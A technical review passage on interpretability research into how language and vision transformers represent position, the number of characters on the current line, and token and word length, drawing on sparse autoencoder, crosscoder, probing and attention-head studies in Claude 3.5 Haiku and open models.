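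The most direct comparison of the two kinds of embedding comes from image models. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi et al., 2026) trained SAEs on transformers that divide an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. In four models with learned position vectors like GPT-2's, about 20 of 3,840 latents encoded position. In the main model, nine of these covered successive bands of one or two rows, and another nine did the same for columns. Setting the position latents to zero cut the accuracy of a linear probe for a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing random latents lowered it only to 99.1%.

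They also tested whether the models use these latents, which the layer 0 study of GPT-2 did not do. Moving the latents' activations to the same patch of another image lowered classification accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Moving them between patches of the same image, so that they encoded the wrong positions, lowered it by 24 to 31 points more.

These latents do not contain all the information about position. When Mannes and colleagues zeroed them but added back the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, the probe's accuracy recovered to between 57% and 93%. They may also have missed some latents, because they ranked each latent by its mean activation in its most active row or column divided by its mean over the whole grid, which favours narrow bands. A latent whose activation rose steadily from 0 in the top row to its maximum in the bottom row would score only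 2, while the latents they selected averaged between 5.2 and 9.8.

In the rotary image models, the most selective latents averaged at most 3.4, and none resembled a set of coordinates. This is weak evidence that no such latents exist, because the SAEs also distorted the models' spatial structure. A probe identified a patch's row and column with 95% to 100% accuracy at the image's border, but only 14% to 56% in the interior. The border gives a rotary model a fixed reference point, as the first few tokens of a text do. The language model Gemma 2 also uses rotary embeddings, and some of its dense latents track position in the context.

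## Characters since the last line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models

GPT-2 receives each token's position as part of its input, but no language model receives the number of characters on the current line. Many models need this count to continue emails, court rulings and source code, which often have a maximum line width, because they have to predict a line break when the next word no longer fits. A model receives tokens as index numbers, which do not indicate their length in characters, so it has to learn each token's length and add up the lengths since the last line break.

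In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

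Researchers looked for the character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break, including those in the current token. One of their test prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum". With its leading space and full stop, that word takes up ten characters, so the model should break the line first.

They searched for the count with a crosscoder, which differs from an SAE in that it covers several layers with one shared set of latents. Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to:

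$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b^{(m)} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(m)}$$

Here $m$ is the layer. Gurnee and colleagues' crosscoder had 10 million latents and was "weakly causal", meaning that each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. If the model carries a quantity unchanged through ten layers, a crosscoder needs only one set of latents for it, while ten separate SAEs would need one each. The encoder works like an SAE's, so a tuned latent is again a sign of a curve.

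### Ten tuned latents for 150 counts

To find latents for the count, Gurnee and colleagues computed each latent's mean activation at every count and looked for smooth tuning curves with a large variance. They found ten such latents in the first layers. Each fires over one range of counts, and the ranges overlap so that, for most counts, two latents are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, a pattern also seen in how brains represent numbers. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

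The ten latents cover 150 character counts. If exactly two neighbours were active at a time, there would be only nine different pairs, each covering about 17 characters on average. Knowing which pair was active would leave a typical error of about 5 characters, and any further precision would have to come from the sizes of the activations. These sizes do carry a lot of information. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the residual stream from these ten latents alone, the average vector at each count came close to the true average. The rebuilt curve had mild kinks near the latents' own directions, as expected, because a mixture of two fixed directions stays in one plane, and the plane changes when one latent turns off and the next turns on.

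Crosscoders of three different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, so the division into about ten ranges doesn't seem to depend on the choice of dictionary. But some latents depend on more than the character count. Gurnee and colleagues describe three that cover roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters. One fires at every line width, another fires more on long lines, and the third fires more near the end of a line. The three would look almost the same if their activations were averaged over all line widths.

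When Gurnee and colleagues read examples, they saw dozens of latents that were vaguely about line breaks. They could tell these latents apart only after running them on text with known counts. They had first tried training linear probes, but made little progress because they did not yet know which quantities to probe for. For example, they had not separated the character count from the line width.

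### Why a linear probe can succeed on a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters. This result shows that the count rises almost steadily along some direction. It doesn't show that the model stores the count only as length along that direction, because the vector can also move in other directions, which the probe doesn't measure.

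Suppose that the count moves the vector around half a circle, from 0° at the lowest count to 180° at the highest. No part of this path is straight. The best linear probe reads off the cosine of the angle, and its score is

$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

which is practically the same as the measured value. A score of 0.985 therefore cannot distinguish a straight line from half a circle.

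To see the path, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream at each of the 150 character counts and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the averages. PCA finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much variance each accounts for. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it took six components to account for 95% of the variance, whereas one would account for all of it if the averages lay on a line. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

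The average vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts further apart have a negative cosine, and at still larger distances the cosine becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the ripples that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing. They attribute it to fitting many counts into few dimensions. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, but that requires many dimensions.

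A closed loop of counts gives a simple example. Let $\phi$ be the angle between two counts on the loop. If a five-dimensional code gives equal weight to a constant, a wave with one cycle around the loop and a wave with two, the cosine between two counts is

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\phi + 2\cos 2\phi}{5}$$

This is 1 at 0°, falls to −0.25 at 108° and rises to 0.2 at 180°. The crosscoder's decoder directions ring in the same way, so neighbouring latents in the bank point partly in the same direction, while some more distant ones point partly in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with similar ringing. This makes crowding a plausible cause of the ringing, though the simulation included nothing specific to language models.

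### Removing the count and changing it

To check whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues removed the top components from the residual stream at one early layer. Compared with removing the same number of random directions, this had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Removing a whole subspace can destroy unrelated information that shares its directions. They think this is less likely for the character count because its subspace is active at most tokens, which leaves less room for other features.

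They also changed the count to chosen values. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the count is 42, they replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for another count $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this edit at three neighbouring early layers and for the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count 6 lower to keep the two consistent. Editing only the part of the vector inside the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. "Aluminum" would just fit at a count of 40, so if the edit fully controls the count, the prediction should switch at about that value.

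This experiment is close to a dose-response test, and the edited vectors stay near ones that occur in ordinary text. It is strong evidence, though from a single prompt, that the subspace carries the count the model acts on. The evidence about the latents is less direct, because the edit moved the vector along the curve of averages without setting any latent's activation. Since ten latents reconstruct that curve closely, editing their activations would probably have a similar effect.

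### How attention heads compare the count with the line width

The model must also determine the line width. A separate set of latents fires on line-break tokens and encodes the length of the line that just ended. Because this width is encoded at an earlier token and the character count at the current one, an attention head has to combine them.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for every possible count and every possible width, then compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the probe for a count is most similar to the probe for the same width, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. The query and key matrices of one head, which they call a boundary head, turn the two sets of directions so that each count matches a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity of nearly 1. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern. The boundary head therefore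 attends to the last line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

A single boundary head can't fully distinguish how many characters remain in the line. One head, for example, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model resolves this ambiguity by using several heads with different offsets. In one layer, the first head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all of these values. Later layers compare the result with the length of the next word.

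If this explanation is right, text that draws the counting heads away from the line break should disturb the count. The string "@@" is a good candidate because it marks positions in listings of code changes, where some of these heads attend to it. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the line-break prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that were very disruptive mostly looked like code or delimiters. A string's effect correlated with how much it drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break.

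### The case against a single direction

A transformer could easily represent the character count along a straight line, and Gurnee and colleagues describe a single attention head that would do it. The head gives each token since the last line break a fixed share of attention $\alpha$, and the break gets the remaining $1 - \alpha j$ after $j$ tokens. The break adds nothing to the head's output, while every other token adds a vector in the same direction with a length proportional to the token's character count. The length of the sum is therefore proportional to the number of characters since the break. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, this works for lines of up to 20 tokens.

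The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku's first layer do something similar. One attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Others switch at different points in the line. Each head's output lies almost along a single ray, and only the sum of the outputs is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers raise it to 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues offer two arguments for why the model builds a curve from nearly straight parts, one about resolution and one about computation.

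The resolution argument starts from the normalisation step before each layer, which leaves only the vector's direction. Suppose the count is stored as length along one direction, and the rest of the residual stream is a fixed component of length 10 at right angles to it. The vector for count $s$ makes an angle of $\arctan(s/10)$ with the fixed component. Counts 1 and 2 are 5.6° apart, but 149 and 150 are only 0.03° apart. Making each step 20 times shorter would spread the angles more evenly, but all neighbouring counts would be less than 0.3° apart. Whatever the step size, the angles span less than 90°, so neighbouring counts from 1 to 150 can be at most 0.6° apart on average.

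In six dimensions, a closed curve that combines waves of one, two and three cycles in equal parts can place 150 counts at a constant vector length, with neighboring counts about 5.2° apart. That spacing is nearly nine times the best average for a ray.

The model evidently works with imperfect resolution in these early layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it must distinguish neighbouring counts, because one character can decide whether a word fits. But their own probes, trained to pick the correct count out of 150, have a root-mean-square error of about 5 characters, and the latents' ranges widen at high counts. A ray would still give worse resolution, especially at the end of a long line, where precision matters most for the next token.

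The computation argument is about how a head compares two numbers. If count $i$ and width $k$ are both stored along lines, a head can only compute a score of the form

$$(a i + b)(c k + d)$$

For any given count, this is a straight-line function of the width, so it cannot peak where $k$ is, say, 5 more than $i$. If the two numbers are angles $\omega i$ and $\omega k$ on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by $5\omega$ before taking the product:

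$$\cos\big(\omega(i + 5 - k)\big)$$

This peaks at $k = i + 5$ for every count, as long as the counts span at most one turn. The boundary heads do the same thing on a more complicated curve.

Boundary heads need a curve for the reason given above, but a model could compare two numbers without such heads. One head could copy the width from the last line break to the current token and subtract it along the direction that holds the count, leaving $i - k$. A simple threshold would then detect the end of the line, so the need to compute this comparison does not by itself rule out a single direction. The resolution problem would remain, because both numbers would have to be precise before the subtraction. Gurnee and colleagues found only moderate curvature late in the model, where the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word cover a short range. This also suggests that a long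 range makes strong curvature worthwhile.

### Reproductions in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat these measurements on it. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the technology company T-Tech, looked for the same structure in several open model families. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer. The table gives the best layer for each model. Its typical errors are calculated from $R^2$, assuming the counts are spread evenly over the line.

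| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Typical error, characters | Variance in top 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

All of these scores are well below Claude's 0.985, and none proves that the models count characters. Suppose a model counted only tokens. If token lengths average 4.5 characters, as Gurnee and colleagues report, with a standard deviation of 2.5 (an invented but reasonable figure), multiplying the number of tokens by 4.5 would predict the character count with an $R^2$ of about 0.94. That is higher than any score in the table but lower than Claude's. Controlling for the number of tokens since the last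 break would show whether the open models add up the lengths of individual tokens.

The probe scores are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. T-Tech measured how often each model's top prediction contained a line break where the text had one. GPT-2 models of all sizes scored 12% to 20%, which fits the low probe score. But Pythia-160m scored 36% and Pythia-410m 64%, although Pythia-160m had the slightly higher probe score. The Gemma-3 models scored 64% to 75%, although the linear probe did badly on Gemma-3-4B. The probe may have done badly because the count follows a path that bends back on itself, which is hard to detect with a linear probe. Model size alone does not explain the differences either. GPT-2-XL, at 20%, did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, which T-Tech attributes to the models' training data.

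T-Tech also examined public SAEs for three of the models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2, and ranked latents by how much their mean activation varied across the line. The peaks of the top 20 latents covered almost the entire range from 0 to 149 characters. For example, latent 126269 in Llama's layer 5 peaks near character 62, and latent 44341 in Gemma's layer 11 peaks near character 69. GPT-2's latents were less clean and tended to peak near the ends of the line. These results show that sets of latents tuned to different positions in a line are not unique to crosscoders or to Claude. The automatic labels for these latents often sounded plausible but missed their connection to position.

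Every line in T-Tech's text has the same maximum width, so the number of characters since the last line break and the number remaining always add up to about 150. A latent that peaks at 62 could therefore also be tracking 88 characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width. T-Tech also compared the path of the average vectors with its projection onto the directions of the selected latents, and the two nearly coincided for Gemma and Llama. This establishes that the latents' directions span the curve, but not that their activations correspond to the right place on it, since the projection doesn't involve the encoder.

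The open models differ from Claude in where and how they represent the count. Gurnee and colleagues found an accurate count in Claude after layer 1, but in the open models T-Tech tested, the best layer was never one of the first two. In all of these models except GPT-2, three components held at least 93.9% of the variance, while in Claude it took six to reach 95%. The helix was usually clean in the first three components and less consistent in the next three. Some of these differences may be due to the single line width, because a model that continues text of many widths has more to encode.

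*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) confirmed the main result for Llama-3.1-8B and added an intervention. The probe also did best at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and three components explained 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing these components greatly increased the distance between the model's line breaks and the correct width, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

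In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) identified a general mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for tasks that depend on how many tokens remain, such as writing a sentence of exactly twelve words. Todd and colleagues say this mechanism resembles the helical circuitry for line breaks.

Other ordered quantities gave more mixed results. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found curves with tuned latents when a model could work out the value from the token itself. Values that required combining information from several positions had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The character count is an exception, because it is a sum over many tokens but still has clean representations.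 A possible reason is that the model does this task very well, which Gurnee and colleagues suspect is why the representations they found are so clean.

### Whether PCA creates the curve

PCA produces wave-like curves from many kinds of smooth data, so the particular shape of a helix in a PCA plot, such as its number of turns or its period, may be weak evidence about the model. But PCA only rotates and projects the data, so it could not have turned a straight line of averages into a curve.

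A random walk is a useful comparison. Take 150 vectors in a space with very many dimensions, each of which differs from the previous one by a random step. The only structure in this sequence is that neighbours are similar. Yet component $m$ is approximately a cosine wave in the position $p$, and it holds a predictable share of the variance:

$$\text{PC}_m(p) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi m p}{150}\right), \qquad \text{share}_m = \frac{6}{\pi^2 m^2}$$

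The first three components of a random walk hold 83% of the variance and the first six hold 91%, so one should expect smooth waves in a few components from any sequence of this kind. Claude's first six components hold 95%, only slightly more than the random walk's 91%. The open models' first three hold 94% to 98%, clearly more than the random walk's 83%, but a sequence smoother than a random walk would also have more of its variance in the first few components.

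To estimate the period of the curves, T-Tech measured the angle of each count's average vector in the plane of the first two components, then fitted a straight line to the angles. A full turn took 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B. These values are close to 150, the width of every line in the data, so the period may depend on the line width. T-Tech notes the match but did not test other widths.

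The random walk's first two components also trace an arc around the origin. The same fit gives that arc a period of about 184 characters, or 170 if the two components had equal variance. GPT-2, whose hidden states barely encode the count, had a fitted period of 177, which is within that range. The stronger models' period of 155 is somewhat shorter. Llama's curve also turns by 1.94° per character, or about 289° over the line, while the random walk's two cosine waves can turn by at most 270°. These models may have some structure that a random walk lacks, but the difference is small and another smooth sequence could produce it, so the fitted period is not good evidence that the models have a built-in cycle of 155 characters.

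Wrapping the same documents at 100 and at 300 characters would directly test whether the period comes from the model or from PCA. It should stay near 155 characters if it comes from the model, and change with the width of the window if PCA creates it.

Averaging can also produce a curve when the text has many line widths. High counts occur only on wide lines, so the average vector at count 140 also contains whatever the model encodes about wide lines. If that content does not change in proportion to the count, the averages will follow a curve even if the model encodes the count itself along a straight line. T-Tech's data avoid this problem because the line width never changes, and the curve still appears.

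The ablations do not resolve the objection, because the top components contain most of what distinguishes one count from another. Removing them should therefore harm line breaking whatever shape the averages have. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a fixed width. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but did more harm as the curve formed. This links the curve to the skill, but a count represented along a straight line could also have emerged alongside the skill.

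The tuned latents and the boundary heads are better evidence for a curve, because neither depends on PCA. The SAEs for Gemma and Llama use a fixed threshold, so a latent that peaks near character 62 suggests a curve, unless something else changes with the count. The boundary heads are stronger evidence, because their weights match each count with a slightly larger width across the whole range, and a head cannot do that with two straight lines. So the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a curve that the model uses, even if PCA exaggerates how regular the curve is.

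The exact helix seems to matter less. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to move its count representation closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The model's average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on the task. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, its error was still 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes made by the training.

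## Word and token length

The character count on a line is a sum of token lengths, so a model that keeps this count accurately has to know how many characters each token has. "Length" can also mean the length of a whole word, or of the word the model is about to write. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits the made-up word "Wugs" into "W" and "ugs", so the tokens have 1 and 3 letters and the word has 4. A token's length never changes, so a model can store it with the token. It has to work out the length of a longer word from several tokens, and it can only predict the length of the next word.

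### Learning lengths from token numbers

A language model looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each token number. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that because the vocabulary is finite, a lookup table could hold the number of times a letter occurs in every token, and that these counts add up when tokens are joined. The same is true of length:

$$\text{len}(z_1 z_2 \cdots z_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{len}(z_i)$$

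A model could know every token's length exactly, but it has to infer the lengths from how tokens behave in text. Line breaks in wrapped prose help because they depend on whether the next word fits, and the layout of tables and ASCII art also depends on length. Gurnee and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku for a less obvious case, the first word after a line break. If a line ends $c$ characters short of the maximum width, that word should have at least $c$ letters, since a shorter one would have fitted along with its space. A model that knows token lengths can then rule out many short words.

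Tokenization can also give a model information about the characters in a token. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small model on text in which they had replaced every letter with a random one. A probe on its embeddings still predicted whether a token contained a given letter with 58.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used whole words as tokens, accuracy fell to 50.0%. They traced the difference to the tokenizer's merge rules, which affect which tokens can follow each other. This experiment was about letters, but merge rules might also provide information about length, because tokenizers build long tokens out of short ones.

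*Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens* (Hiraoka and Okazaki, 2024) measures how much information about length language models encode. Hiraoka and Okazaki trained one small neural network to predict the number of characters in a token from its embedding, and another to predict the number in a whole word from the model's output for that word. They tested both networks on tokens or words left out of training. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in characters. The score for exact lengths is a weighted F1, calculated after rounding the predictions, where 100% is perfect.

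| Model | Token: typical error | Token: exact length | Word: typical error | Word: exact length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3.1 | 27% | – | – |
| GloVe | 2.1 | 19% | – | – |
| BERT-base-cased | 1.2 | 42% | 1.9 | 39% |
| T5-base | 1.3 | 28% | 0.9 | 52% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.6 | 75% | 0.6 | 52% |

LLaMA2's embeddings therefore contain quite precise lengths. The models have different vocabularies, so small differences between rows mean little.

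Length also seems easier to extract from embeddings than spelling. Researchers have probed embeddings for letters since at least *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022), and *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could not extract characters from them. Hiraoka and Okazaki's probes were nonlinear, so their results show that the embeddings encode length but don't show how it is arranged.

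### A line or a curve

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, from 1 to 14 characters, and applied PCA. The lengths form a circular pattern in the first two components and oscillate along the third. These three components hold 70% of the variance. (The text describes the plotted vectors as probes and the caption as averaged embeddings, so it is not quite clear which of the two the 70% refers to.)

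This looks like a smaller version of the character-count curve, and the same doubt applies. A random walk of 14 points would look similar, with about 84% of its variance in the first three components, so the circular pattern is weak evidence of a special code for length. The real figure is lower than 84%, which suggests that the averages also differ in ways that neighbouring lengths do not share. Some of this could be noise, especially for lengths with few tokens.

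Other evidence suggests a more linear encoding of length. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for parallelograms among word vectors, such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, where the step from country to capital should be the same in both pairs. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, they found mostly distorted ones, mainly because of differences in word length. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than the other three words. The first principal component of the differences between pairs of words increased linearly with the difference in length between the words' last tokens. The parallelograms became much clearer after they projected out directions unrelated to the words' meaning.

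The two findings are compatible, since a linear probe can read a value from a curve almost perfectly. A line would also be less of a problem for token length than for the character count. After normalisation, adjacent values on a line would be at most 0.6° apart on average for 150 character counts, but could be up to 6.9° apart for 14 token lengths.

One argument for a line is that it makes addition easy. If each token's vector contains its length along a common direction, summing the vectors sums the lengths, whereas a separate category for each length would seem to require an addition table. But this argument proves less than it appears to. Let $v_\ell$ be the vector for length $\ell$, and suppose some direction $w$ satisfies $w \cdot v_\ell = \ell$ for every length. An attention head that gives weight $a_t$ to token $t$ then outputs a vector with

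$$w \cdot \sum_t a_t v_{\ell_t} = \sum_t a_t \ell_t$$

which is the weighted sum of the lengths. A suitable $w$ exists for a line, for many curves and even for 14 unrelated vectors, as long as they are linearly independent. The need to add lengths therefore does not favour a line over these alternatives.

In informal experiments, a linear regression recovered length cleanly from the embeddings of a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, but results conflict on whether models use such a direction. In Pythia-70m, removing the length direction from the embeddings or adding more of it had little or no effect on line breaks. In another model, intervening on a length direction had a large effect on ending lines after 80 characters. These results are anecdotal, with no published effect sizes. If length follows a curve, removing one direction would leave the rest of the curve intact, which could explain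 the null result in Pythia-70m.

In Claude, the first-layer heads that estimate the character count use token length, but perhaps only roughly. Each multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about 4 characters, then corrects the result. One head, for example, shifts its estimate towards 10 to 35 characters when it attends to tokens of fewer than 4 characters, and does the opposite for tokens of 5 or more.

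### Latents for short, medium and long words

Gurnee and colleagues also found layer 0 latents in Claude that respond to short, medium and long tokens. The latents' ranges overlap, so a medium-token latent and a long-token latent can both fire on the same token. This resembles a coarse set of tuned latents, although the activation of a latent for the longest tokens could keep rising with length instead of peaking.

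Some common tokens activate none of these latents. Gurnee and colleagues suspect the cause is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) documented in SAEs. For example, a latent for "the" may already supply whatever the model encodes about three-letter words, leaving nothing for a "short" latent to add.

Absorption can distort a tuning curve. Suppose a "short" latent fires at 2 on every three-letter token except "the" and "and", which make up half of all three-letter tokens in ordinary text. Its mean activation at length 3 is then 1 over ordinary text, but almost 2 over the vocabulary, where each token counts once. Researchers should plot both curves.

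No single latent whose activation rises steadily with word length appears to be documented. Searching by label does not help much, because latents labelled "length" tend to respond to the word "length". On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, latent 28214 of an SAE on Pythia-70m's first layer is labelled "references to the term 'length' in various contexts". Latent 15832 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small has two labels there, one about the technical term "length" and the other about the letters "len".

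An SAE may lack a graded latent for length because it can represent length without one. *Tokenized SAEs Infusing Per Token Biases* reports that a significant portion of the latents in public SAEs fire almost exclusively on a single token. If each common token has its own latent, an SAE can reconstruct length through the decoder directions of these latents. The direction for "the" would include a small "three letters" component, and the direction for "government" a small "ten letters" component. Length would then be spread over thousands of latents that all seem to be about particular words, rather than encoded in the strength of one latent or in a small bank of latents. One could check this by regressing token length on the decoder directions of single-token latents.

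A thorough search for a graded latent would also take little compute. In a model with rotary position embeddings, the vector entering the first layer depends only on the token, so one can run an SAE for that layer's input on the entire vocabulary and compute every latent's tuning curve, much as Chughtai and Lau did for positions in GPT-2.

### Words of several tokens

When a word has more than one token, the model needs attention to find its length. This could happen in early layers. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when words are split into single characters, attention among a word's characters in those layers rebuilds a representation of the whole word. But a head that attends equally to "W" and "ugs" returns their average length of 2, the same as for the single token "is", so the model also needs the number of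 tokens to get 4.

This extra step may explain why LLaMA2 predicts exact lengths less well for words than for tokens. Hiraoka and Okazaki conclude that the models' encoders don't handle the length information in their embeddings well. But the two tests also drew on different sources. The tokens came from each model's vocabulary, and the words were frequent ones in Project Gutenberg's books. Unlike LLaMA2, T5 did better on words than on tokens.

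A good probe score does not mean that the model can report what it encodes. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, although linear probes could find the counts in their early and middle layers. The researchers attribute the failure to components in the last layers that suppress the correct answer. They tested how often a single letter occurs, not word length, but a model could likewise fail to state a word's length and still use it to break lines.

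### Whether the next word fits

To break a line correctly, Claude has to compare the characters remaining, $i$, with the length of the next token, $j$. The token fits if $i - j \geq 0$, although Gurnee and colleagues give this as the condition for breaking the line, which contradicts their definitions. They averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model for each value of $i$ and of $j$ from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and are only moderately curved, so a single plane separates the combinations that fit from those that don't.

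If we ignore the curvature, this is easy to verify. Let the model write $x = i\,r + j\,q$, where $r$ and $q$ are directions of length 1 with cosine $c$. Then

$$x \cdot (r - q) = (1 - c)(i - j)$$

which is negative exactly when the token is too long. At a right angle, $c$ is 0 and the result is $i - j$. Orthogonality isn't strictly necessary, because a cosine of 0.5 would only halve the result and make it more vulnerable to noise. The comparison fails only if both numbers use the same direction, so that the vector contains nothing but their sum.

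The boundary heads earlier in the model needed curves because they compare numbers stored at two different tokens. Here both numbers are in the same vector, so subtracting one from the other is enough.

Applied to real text, the plane predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position before a line break scores higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. The number of characters remaining may explain most of this result, so it is not strong evidence that the model uses the next token's length. If token lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 8 and positions had 1 to 15 characters left, a rule that ignored the next token and predicted a break when few characters remained would reach an AUC of 0.93. A fairer test would measure whether the plane still separates breaks from non-breaks when the number of remaining characters is held fixed.

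The late latents are more convincing. "Break predictors" fire only when the most likely next token is longer than the space remaining, and "break suppressors" only when it would barely fit. Boundary latents, about a third of the way through the model, detect the approaching end of a line regardless of the next token's length. In the prompt that ends before "aluminum", the two strongest inputs to the break predictor are a boundary latent and a latent that promotes the word "aluminum". Neither is a latent for long words. The length information may come from the "aluminum" latent itself, as expected if each word's latent also carries that word's length.

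Some of these late latents also change the probabilities of other tokens according to their length. A break predictor and a break suppressor both make longer tokens less likely, which makes sense because even an unexpected word has to fit on the line.

This account covers only the next token, which may be just the first part of a word. With one character left on the line, "W" would fit but "Wugs" would not, so the model should break the line before it writes "W". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model must have another mechanism for words of several tokens, but they could not identify it.

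### Common words are short

The main difficulty in finding a latent for length is that length varies with so much else. Short words tend to be frequent function words such as "of" and "the", while long words tend to be rarer content words. Suppose a latent's activation correlates at 0.6 with length and at −0.7 with log frequency, and length and log frequency correlate at −0.6 with each other. The partial correlation with length is

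$$\frac{0.6 - (-0.6)(-0.7)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.36)(1 - 0.49)}} = \frac{0.18}{0.57} \approx 0.32$$

This latent has a partial correlation of −0.53 with log frequency, controlling for length. It is therefore better described as responding to rare words, though some relationship with length remains.

Even the partial correlation of 0.32 may be too high. Researchers rarely know how often each token occurred in a model's training data, so they use frequencies from another collection of text, and controlling for these imperfect estimates removes only part of the confound. If the estimates correlate at 0.9 with the true frequencies, and the errors are random, the true correlations with log frequency are about −0.78 for the activation and −0.67 for length. The partial correlation between activation and length then drops to 0.17.

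Word frequency cannot explain everything that models encode about length. Word2Vec and GloVe learn their vectors from which words appear near each other, so the vectors reflect meaning, word class and, to some extent, frequency. Yet Hiraoka and Okazaki predicted exact lengths far less accurately from these vectors than from LLaMA2's embeddings. This supports a real length signal in LLaMA2's embeddings, but any particular latent could still be encoding rarity instead of length.

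Matching is an alternative to partial correlation. Sato and Sasano used it when length was the confound, since long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. When they matched the length distributions of tokens with and without the letter, the probe's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2. To study length itself, one would compare long and short tokens of equal frequency. But rare short tokens are often fragments like "ugs", while common long ones are whole words, so matching on frequency can introduce a new confound. Comparing only whole words would be safer.

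Leading spaces cause a similar problem. Many tokenizers treat "the" with and without a space before it as different tokens. Gurnee and colleagues include the space in their character counts, whereas Hiraoka and Okazaki leave out the markers that tokenizers use for spaces. If half of all tokens start with a space, and the number of letters has a standard deviation of 2.5 and does not depend on the space, a latent that only detected the space would correlate at about 0.2 with a character count that includes the space. Counting only letters would remove this correlation.

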